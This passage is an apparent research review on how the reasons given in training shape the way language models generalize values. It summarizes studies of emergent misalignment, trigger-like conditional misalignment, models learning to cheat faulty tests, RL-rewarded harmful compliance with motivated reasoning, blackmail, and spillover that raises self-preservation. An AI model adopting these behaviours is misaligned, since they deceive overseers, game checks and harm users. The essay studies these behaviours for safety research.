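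Rewriting could have improved the reasons, but it could also have changed the recommendations, corrected mistakes or made the advice clearer. The study therefore shows that high-quality responses with explanations generalize much better than good conduct without explanations, but not how much of the benefit comes from the reasons. A more decisive experiment would compare equally polished responses that recommend the same action for different reasons, such as respect for the victim and fear of getting caught.

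### Insecure code for a good cause

Experiments on harmful conduct can hold the response more strictly fixed. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on narrowly harmful examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans.

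The finding later appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

Betley et al. also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the user's request to give a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned. They still learned to write insecure code, since *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that they did so about as often as models trained without the educational reason. Because the code was the same in both data sets, the reason in the request must have made the difference.

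One interpretation is that the model learns what kind of assistant would give such a response. Someone who secretly gives a user dangerous code is probably malicious, while someone who provides it for a class is being helpful. Only training on the first case makes the model more likely to act maliciously in other situations.

Later tests complicate this account. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data the usual unrelated questions, but worded the prompts to resemble the training requests. A prompt might mention preparing materials for a class and end by saying the purpose was legitimate. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wording and almost never without it. One model, asked about gender roles this way, answered that women belong in the kitchen. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o,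 at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with either wording.

So the educational reason had partly confined the misalignment to certain prompts instead of preventing it. The prompts that brought it back didn't ask for anything harmful, which means the models were not simply following instructions.

A reason can also become a cue that triggers behavior regardless of its meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training examples that lead GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler. Each example gives a harmless fact from his life, such as a liking for Wagner, in a distinctive format. To give the model another reason for these answers, the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, a technique called inoculation prompting.

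When the researchers later used the distinctive format without the instruction, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the instruction, they did so almost every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt an unexpected character. If the models had learned only that the instruction justified the behavior, the opposite instruction should not have triggered it. Results varied widely between training runs. When training used a differently worded inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it led the models to claim the identity.

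The framing of harmful answers can matter even without further training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put the same harmful answers in a model's prompt either as demonstrations of how to behave or as evidence of what a third party had said. Across ten sets of examples, presenting them as demonstrations raised misalignment on unrelated questions by 30.0 percentage points for finance answers and 31.6 for sports answers, a difference that the harmful text alone would not predict.

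### Correct answers that teach cheating

Harmful reasons can also accompany good conduct. Researchers showed this by training GPT-4o-mini on programming problems, each with several tests, one of which was incorrect. A model could cheat by writing code that passed the incorrect test.

Researchers told a model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its responses. They discarded those responses and checked the rest by hand. Then they trained the model on these honest solutions, leaving the instruction to cheat out of the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before training.

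The final code was correct in every training example, but about half of the responses mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a test incorrectly expected 20 for 10, 20 and 0. The reasoning pointed out the error and discussed a workaround, but the final function was correct. Fine-tuning makes all of this text more likely, including the discussion of cheating.

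When the researchers trained on the same responses but kept the instruction to cheat in the prompt, cheating fell. The instruction already accounted for the responses' focus on the tests, so training was less likely to turn that focus into a general habit.

Another possible explanation is that a model's outputs can pass its tendencies to copies of the same model in ways that a reader can't detect. To test this, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often before the training. But in every model, cheating was higher after training without the instruction than after training with it. A hidden signal that works only between copies can't fully explain this difference.

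Training on the code alone, or on reasoning rewritten to ignore the tests, would have been more conclusive. The training set was also small, at 146 examples, and all the problems were of one kind. But the experiment shows that perfectly labeled answers don't guarantee good conduct, even on problems just like those in training. It also supports Kutasov and colleagues' view that the text around a good action affects what a model learns from it.

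### When later examples disagree

Commercial models go through several kinds of training, and later examples may conflict with the reasons learned earlier. Baines and colleagues studied this with an invented shipping business, in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages. A document called the Charter sets out which crews qualify and gives priority to those with the fewest voyages that year, without mentioning price. The alternative motive, Coin, is to choose the cheapest crew.

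The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They trained another copy on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then learned from 8,192 example assignments in which the crew favored by the Charter was also the cheapest. On test assignments where the Charter favored a more expensive crew, the first copy chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the examples were consistent with either rule, and the documents determined which one the model followed.

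The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive. The Charter-trained model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

This result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of examples fit both motives. All the examples that could distinguish between the motives favored the new one. To continue the comparison with updating a belief, suppose a Charter follower would choose the cheaper crew by mistake 10% of the time, and a Coin follower would choose it 90% of the time. Each conflicting example then divides the odds in favor of the Charter by 9, and ten of them divide the odds by about 3.5 billion. A reasonable learner would switch to the Coin after far fewer than 164 such examples.

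But the experiment still gives developers serious reason to doubt that documents will protect a model from mistakes in later training. Baines and colleagues found something similar with the email agent. When they replaced 2% of the example conversations with ones that broke the spec, the rate of harmful actions by the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%, so the documents limited the damage but didn't prevent it. When 20% of the conversations were replaced, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67%.

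The documents also only partly extended good conduct to rules that the example assignments did not illustrate. In one version of the shipping experiment, the assignments illustrated five of the Charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time after training on documents about all seven, and 19% of the time without that training. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions, so some of what looked like learning from principles was learning from examples.

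Reinforcement learning (RL) weakened the effect further. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without written reasoning, the Charter documents increased Charter choices by 34 percentage points after SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after RL on the same kind of assignments. The RL-trained models mostly chose profit, whichever documents they had read.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar loss of influence in a model resembling its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing good actions and another on the same number about AI systems choosing bad ones. Both copies then went through SFT and RL on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Afterward, they still answered differently on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents. On realistic agent tasks, however, both copies had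 about the same average scores as a model trained on neither set.

This is consistent with the result for the email agent, because OpenAI used stories instead of a spec and deliberately left out safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues got their best results when they combined documents with examples of the intended conduct. OpenAI's study shows that even many relevant documents may have little lasting effect without such examples.

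### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

It would be a harder test of explained values to reward a model for violating them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, one of three constitutions with the same five rules. The rules told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer certain cheeses. The constitutions differed in the reason they gave:

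- **Bare rules** came with no reason.
- **Assigned rules** applied because the constitution assigned them to the model.
- **Value-grounded rules** followed from the rule to favor America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on people trusting American AI.

The researchers taught each model its constitution with documents, example responses and RL. Before continuing, they checked that the training had worked. The models nearly always chose the approved cheeses and American companies. When asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with value-grounded rules cited benefits to America.

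They then used RL to reward the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from answering 8% of such requests to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on constitutions reached 60% in the same time and had almost caught up by 120 steps. The kind of reason made little difference, and the three models were about equally harmful at the end. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned just as slowly, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

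In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks and left out the model trained on bare rules. The other two models both learned to cheat, and the difference between them was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Mixing in further training on the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with constitutions reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". After the same RL, gpt-oss-20b did so in 34% of its harmful answers, and it often gave no justification at all. Howe and Carroll had found such motivated reasoning when the principles were in the prompt. Here the models had learned the principles in training, and the value-grounded model used motivated reasoning about as often as the others.

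This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that explanations reduce policy misuse. But Khursheed and colleagues directly and repeatedly rewarded their models for misconduct, whereas Li, Wichers and colleagues did not. Li, Wichers and colleagues also explained the purpose of each rule, while the value-grounded constitution derived honesty and the avoidance of harm from loyalty to America. That loyalty may be a poor reason for refusing to help someone make a weapon, particularly if the weapon would not affect America's reputation.

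The result is evidence against the idea that any reason will make a rule hold up better under pressure, but a better reason still might. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one model size and trained each constitution once, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

Some of the training's effect survived where RL had not rewarded the opposite behavior. After learning to cheat on agentic programming tasks, the models with constitutions still cheated on short text tasks about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. This may help explain why Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through RL, because their RL rewarded harmless behavior.

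### Forecasting from the reasons a model gives

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the reasons and then measured the resulting behavior. Someone who knew that GLM-4.5-Air had read the Charter documents and seen only ambiguous examples could forecast that it would usually follow the Charter. That forecast would be based on the model's training history, as Brown and Young's forecasts for their maze agents were. To forecast from observed reasons, someone would have to start with the trained model and find out what its reasons are.

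A model's answers in an interview can be a poor guide to its behavior. Baines and colleagues interviewed two Charter-trained models, one that had seen only ambiguous examples and one that had also seen 164 conflicting ones. The two had similar knowledge of the Charter and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit, but one followed the Charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

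Reading a model's reasoning did not always help predict its behavior either. When Baines and colleagues let the Gemma model write out its reasoning, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Khursheed and colleagues' models gave different reasons for their preferences but responded to the new rewards in much the same way.

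Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's answers about its values can help predict its behavior. Among models trained on different collections of documents about the constitution, those that remembered the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. But larger collections could improve both memory and conduct, so collection size might predict blackmail just as well. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so it is unclear which answer a forecaster should use.

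Motivated reasoning might be more useful as a warning. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could catch a model learning to break its rules during training by checking its reasoning for arguments to set them aside. This would predict harmful answers only if such arguments appeared before those answers became common. It would also miss many cases in models like the original gpt-oss-20b, which usually answered harmful requests without arguing about the rules.

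## Forecasting changes in values

A forecaster could look at how a model reasons about moral questions instead of asking it about its values. For example, the forecaster might predict that a model that argues from duty will keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good, including in situations its training never covered. Some researchers have measured this kind of reasoning or trained models to use it. Others have tried to forecast changes in values from different evidence, such as how the same training changed another model.

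### Reasons from duty and from outcomes

Consequentialism judges an action by its results, while deontology judges it by whether it respects moral duties and rules. A consequentialist would tell a lie that prevented serious harm, but a strict deontologist would refuse.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave language models 640 versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. Another AI model then labeled the models' reasons from a list of eight consequentialist reasons, such as saving the most lives, and eight deontological ones, such as treating everyone equally.

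The table shows the share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones, averaged across models. A score of 1 means all the reasons were consequentialist, and −1 means they were all deontological.

| Subject of the dilemma | Reasoning before the choice | Explanation after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
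| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| All | 0.052 | 0.230 |

The overall average of 0.052 for reasoning before a choice is close to an even split between deontological and consequentialist reasons, though Samway and colleagues describe that reasoning as mainly deontological. There was a clearer shift toward consequentialist reasons, on all four subjects, when models explained a choice afterward.

The same model could therefore get a different label depending on when it gives its reasons. The label also depends on the dilemma. Every model used more consequentialist reasons when one group was larger than the other, since one choice would then save more lives.

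The labels can also lead to the wrong forecast. Models that reasoned before choosing saved the larger group more often than models that chose first (0.792 versus 0.641, where 1 means always saving the larger group), even though more deontological reasoning would be expected to make a model less concerned with numbers. Models that often appealed to equality, which is classed as a deontological reason, also tended to save the larger group. If every life counts equally, five lives may count for more than one, so the same reason could fit either label.

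Individual reasons were more informative than the two broad labels. Across models, reasons given before a choice correlated much more strongly with the choice than explanations given afterward. Moral reasoning written before a decision is therefore a better basis for forecasts, although this study didn't test whether it predicts choices in other kinds of dilemma.

A model can also change its reasoning style within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. At each step, an AI grader divided 100 points among five ethical theories. The top-scoring theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and it stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of answers.

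Some of these changes may be small. The most common leading theory at each step averaged only 24 to 29 points, so a slight change in the grader's scoring could have changed which theory led. The prompts may also have contributed to the changes. All three models turned toward utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that seeks the greatest overall well-being, at the step that asked them to consider multiple perspectives.

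Mixing theories isn't necessarily a fault. In another test, by Huang and colleagues, six OpenAI models gave the benchmark's answer 60.8% of the time when they could use any theory, and 53.4% when they had to use only one.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the language of the prompt also affects the strength of moral-value language in a model's reasoning and how that strength changes from step to step. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a model that behaves consistently may not have one coherent moral theory inside it. To be useful in a forecast, a label such as "deontological" would have to specify the kind of dilemma, the language, and whether the reasons came before or after the choice.

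### Training on one moral theory

If a model has no settled reasoning style, developers might be able to give it one. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do.

They started with 680 dilemmas on which people disagreed, each with two possible actions. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma according to each theory and picked an action for each. In the soldier's dilemma, it chose killing the enemy under utilitarianism and sparing him under the other two theories. An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, trained on 119 of them and tested on 50 others.

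The model earned 3 points for choosing the target theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could also earn up to 2 points for using words associated with the theory in its reasoning.

To score a model, An and Du first calculated s, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how often the model chose the actions favored by a theory. They then compared the three theories with the formula

score for theory f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ_g exp(s_g / τ)

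where the sum covers all three theories, so their scores add up to 1. The number τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences. For example, suppose that a model chose the utilitarian action 60% of the time and the actions favored by each of the other theories 40% of the time. With τ = 0.1, its utilitarian score would be 0.79.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
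|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The target scores rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, but training on virtue ethics produced no gain. An and Du attribute the lack of gain to the model's existing preference for virtue ethics, but a starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

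The gains don't mean the models made the intended choice 75.7 or 45.0 percentage points more often. Since s can't exceed 1, the utilitarian model's scores are possible only if τ is below about 0.24, and a τ that small magnifies differences considerably. An and Du also reported the highest test score each model reached during training. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse, so a developer who couldn't see the test results might not have stopped training there.

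An and Du's test dilemmas are what the first section calls held-out ID inputs, like 47 + 38. They came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, had the same two-option format, and were labeled by the same AI model. An and Du call them out-of-distribution because the models hadn't trained on them. The experiment shows that a model can learn to make a theory's choices on new dilemmas of a familiar kind, but it doesn't show what a model trained on utilitarianism would do with, for example, a company's email account.

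The researchers always rewarded both the choice and the wording, so the experiment also can't show whether the reasoning helped the choices generalize. Training on the choices alone might have worked as well.

### Forecasting spillover between 24 traits

Training a model on one value can unintentionally change others. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for 24 traits, including honesty, power-seeking, spitefulness and the three kinds of moral reasoning that An and Du studied.

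They brought out each trait in four ways:

- **System prompt:** standing instructions told the model to show the trait.
- **Examples in the prompt:** the model saw eight responses that showed the trait.
- **SFT:** the model trained on 50 such responses.
- **RL:** the model earned reward for showing the trait.

The study used Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model (before its training as an assistant), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. An AI judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 on at least 100 test questions. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

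S(A → B) = score for B after bringing out A − score for B before

The researchers first rescaled the scores so that one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores for that trait vary.

They then tested ways of forecasting the spillover from SFT, and scored each by its rank correlation with the measured effects.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with SFT spillover |
|---|---|
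| SFT for the same trait on other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average effect of SFT for other traits | 0.58 |
| RL for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | about 0.34 |
| SFT on data meant to bring out no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

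One baseline is the average effect of SFT for other traits. For example, to forecast how training for honesty changes power-seeking, it averages the changes in power-seeking after training for spitefulness, cooperation and so on. This baseline ignores the content of the honesty training, but its forecasts were much better than Claude's, even though Claude could read the definitions and test questions for every trait.

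Hunter and colleagues call this common change "drift". After SFT, Qwen3.5-9B tended to care less about users, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient, whichever trait the researchers had targeted. These changes resembled the differences between Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, with a correlation of 0.88 across traits. Fine-tuning may therefore have undone some of the model's training as an assistant.

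*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found changes that the training data was not designed to produce. It tracked models' preferences for particular animals during fine-tuning on data that was not meant to convey any preference. The preferences still shifted, often irregularly, and initially stronger preferences fluctuated more. The paper recommends comparing a model that has had targeted training with one that has had neutral training, and not only with the original model.

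Drift may also explain some of the 0.71 correlation between models. If fine-tuning makes most models refuse fewer harmful requests, one model's results will help forecast another's even if the target trait makes little difference. A stricter test would subtract each model's drift before comparing the models' results.

The way researchers bring out a trait matters too. Examples in the prompt predict the effects of SFT well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, with a correlation of 0.67, but poorly in the finished assistant, with a correlation of 0.16. A forecast therefore needs to account for how a model became more honest, not only that it did.

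When the researchers told Claude to assume a current theory, its predictions were not clearly better than when it used its own judgment. The theories included the ideas that fine-tuning teaches a surface style, that it selects a persona, and that traits vary together as they do in people. Claude's correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35.

### Good traits with bad side effects

Some of the effects would have surprised almost anyone. The table lists changes that were positive in all three models after SFT, with their averages.

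| Trained trait | Trait that increased | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Deontological ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Training for cooperation also made the models less agreeable and less caring toward users, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest.

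The result for deontological ethics is a direct reason not to forecast a model's values from its style of moral reasoning. Across the study, deontological ethics tended to rise and fall with honesty and cooperation, while self-preservation didn't clearly belong to any group of traits. Someone who knew this would probably have expected duty-based training to make a model more honest and cooperative, with little effect on self-preservation.

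But duty-based reasoning may not have caused the whole increase. The +0.57 is relative to the original model, so it may include drift. Training on benign traits also raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and they acknowledge that example responses for one trait give subtle cues about others. For example, a dutiful response might also be stubborn.

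One of the 24 traits, expected-value reasoning, was a reasoning style. A model scores high if it weighs the probability and size of every outcome, and low if it focuses on the worst or most striking one. Human psychology predicted changes in this trait very poorly, with a correlation of 0.12, against 0.49 to 0.71 for traits such as narcissism and power-seeking. Training for spitefulness changed expected-value reasoning far more than training for expected-value reasoning changed spitefulness.

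This suggests that a change in reasoning style can be a side effect of a change in values. However, the researchers treated reasoning style as an outcome to forecast, and didn't test whether a model's style before training helps predict how its other traits will change.

The wording of the training text can also influence a model's values. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) fine-tuned small models on sets of 100 passages related to animal welfare. Llama-3.2-1B had a pro-welfare score of 0.774 before training, 0.805 after training on assertive passages and 0.663 after training on hedged ones. Most sets of passages lowered this model's score, which again resembles drift. Because the comparison was between wordings, it doesn't show that a different way of reasoning would have the same effect.

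### Comparing values by their activations

Running every training experiment in advance would be expensive. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the results from activations recorded before training on each value.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as telling people uncomfortable truths and respecting their choices. For each of 49 of these values, they trained a separate copy of a model on that value and measured how the training affected all 66. They did this with four base models and two training methods, SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one response over another. This produced eight tables of 49 by 66 effects.

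To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a gardener demands a definite answer about pruning roses before a frost. The model can give a confident answer or admit that local conditions matter. If a is the model's average score for a value before training and a′ is its score afterward, the effect is

(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

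A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap and counts as 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

The researchers built what they call a persona vector for each value in four steps:

1. Prompt the model to write responses that support the value and responses that oppose it.
2. Record the activations for both sets.
3. Subtract the average activations for the opposing responses from the average for the supporting ones, which gives one vector per layer.
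4. Use the vector from the layer where adding it to the model's activations best brings out the value. For the larger models, use a layer at the same relative depth as in the smaller ones.

They then compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They forecast that training on one value will strengthen another more if their vectors are more similar. A related method uses the direction in which training would push the activations.

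The best activation-based forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while forecasts that compared written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. A forecast that compared the text of example responses did substantially better than the description-based ones, so part of the activation-based forecasts' advantage comes from using examples of behavior instead of descriptions.

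Written definitions may still contain useful information. In Hunter and colleagues' study, Claude read definitions, test questions and grading instructions, but no results, and its forecasts had a correlation of about 0.34. The two studies used different traits, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But judging what a definition implies is different from measuring how similar two definitions sound.

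### Using a correlation of 0.45

A rank correlation of 0.45 means the order of the forecasts accounts for about 20% of the variation in the order of the effects (0.45² ≈ 0.20). If forecasts and effects follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern, a developer who used the forecasts to pick the larger of two effects would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a correlation of 0.05, the developer would be right about 52% of the time.

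Suppose the developer wants to find the 10% of effects that weaken a value most. About 30% of the effects that the forecast places in that group would belong there, compared with 10% of effects chosen at random. The forecast would also miss about 70% of the worst effects. The developer could use it to help decide what to test first after training, but not what to leave untested.

Results from the same training on another model give a better forecast. In Liu and colleagues' study, the tables of effects for different models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same, and at 0.58 to 0.69 when one model used SFT and the other used DPO. Small models were about as useful for forecasting effects in larger models as in other small ones, so a developer could measure side effects on a small model before training a large one. Hunter and colleagues also found that other models trained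 in the same way gave the best forecast.

These correlations may also include drift. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of representing values, but didn't compare them with a forecast based on the average effect of training on other values. Such a baseline might do better than 0.45, as drift did in Hunter and colleagues' study.

Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model would hold a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values and measured each set's coherence by the average similarity of its vectors. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values, as though the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence calculated from written descriptions did not significantly predict whether models would do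 so. However, the researchers deliberately chose sets with a wide range of coherence, so the correlation would probably be weaker for sets chosen at random.

### Distance from harmful training data

Other researchers have forecast where a harmful change will appear, rather than which values it will affect. For example, emergent misalignment after training on insecure code or bad medical advice appears more often on some questions than on others.

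Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the harm was greatest on questions similar to the training data. They ran each original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations to get a central point. They then measured

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between a new prompt's activations and the central point

An AI judge scored each model's answers to 822 prompts after harmful fine-tuning. Harmfulness tended to fall as distance increased, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models' answers, so the fine-tuning must have created the pattern.

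This correlation was calculated from group averages, so it isn't directly comparable with the much lower figure of 0.45. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average harmfulness. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so forecasts for single prompts would be less accurate. They also reported the result from the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results.

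Another possible explanation is that open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. For the three training sets that contained advice, open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data. This wasn't true of the fourth set, insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain all the results.

Similarity includes format as well as subject. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that prompts worded like the training requests could bring back misalignment that ordinary questions didn't reveal.

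Li, Dai and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuned models had not simply adopted an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but it doesn't rule out a persona that becomes stronger as prompts become more like the training data.

It is also unclear how much differently trained models have in common. Li, Dai and colleagues identified directions in models' activations associated with misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same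 in every fine-tuned model studied. Both results could be correct if the same heads produce different directions after different training.

Distance stopped predicting harmfulness when the researchers changed only a question's wording. They paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them, which sometimes changed the harmfulness of the answers considerably. In the settings they tested, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harmfulness on other prompts predicted it better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting that direction requires results from the fine-tuned model, so developers can't use it to predict harmfulness before training.

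*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for using activations. The study used activations from two Qwen models before fine-tuning to predict how well-behaved their answers to individual questions would be afterward. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation, but they also required the fine-tuned model's scores on some questions to predict the rest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original model can't fully determine which questions get bad answers, because fine-tuning it on different data leads to bad answers on different questions.

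### Similarity or reasoning style?

A forecast based on distance treats a fine-tuned model somewhat like an exemplar-based reasoner. It assumes that what the model learned will affect its response to a new prompt more if that prompt resembles the training prompts. A forecast based on reasoning style assumes the model has learned a principle and will apply it wherever it is relevant, even in an unfamiliar setting.

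The two forecasts often agree, just as the nearest-example guesser and column addition agree on most sums. They differ when a situation is unlike the training data but clearly falls under the principle. In the cheese experiments, for example, a forecast based on a principle of affordability would predict the model's preference for cheaper transportation. A forecast based on distance from the cheese conversations might not predict it, although the training data also included documents about affordability.

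Forecasts based on similarity currently have much better evidence than forecasts based on reasoning style. Researchers have tested similarity forecasts against measured changes in both values and harmful behavior, and the forecasts beat chance in most of those tests. For reasoning style, studies so far show that models' moral reasons correlate with their choices in the same dilemmas, and that training can change both. Forecasting from reasoning style would be easier because it needs only the model's written reasoning, but the style would first have to stay stable long enough to measure.

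No study appears to test distance from the training data against moral reasoning as a predictor. Li, Dai and colleagues compared distance with a misalignment direction and with evil personas, but not with the models' moral reasoning. An and Du trained models on different moral theories, but didn't measure how far the test dilemmas were from the training ones. Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same choices, one with utilitarian reasons and the other with deontological reasons. They would then give both models dilemmas at various distances from the training data, including some where the two theories disagree. If the models gave the same answers where the theories disagree, knowing their reasons would not have improved the forecast.
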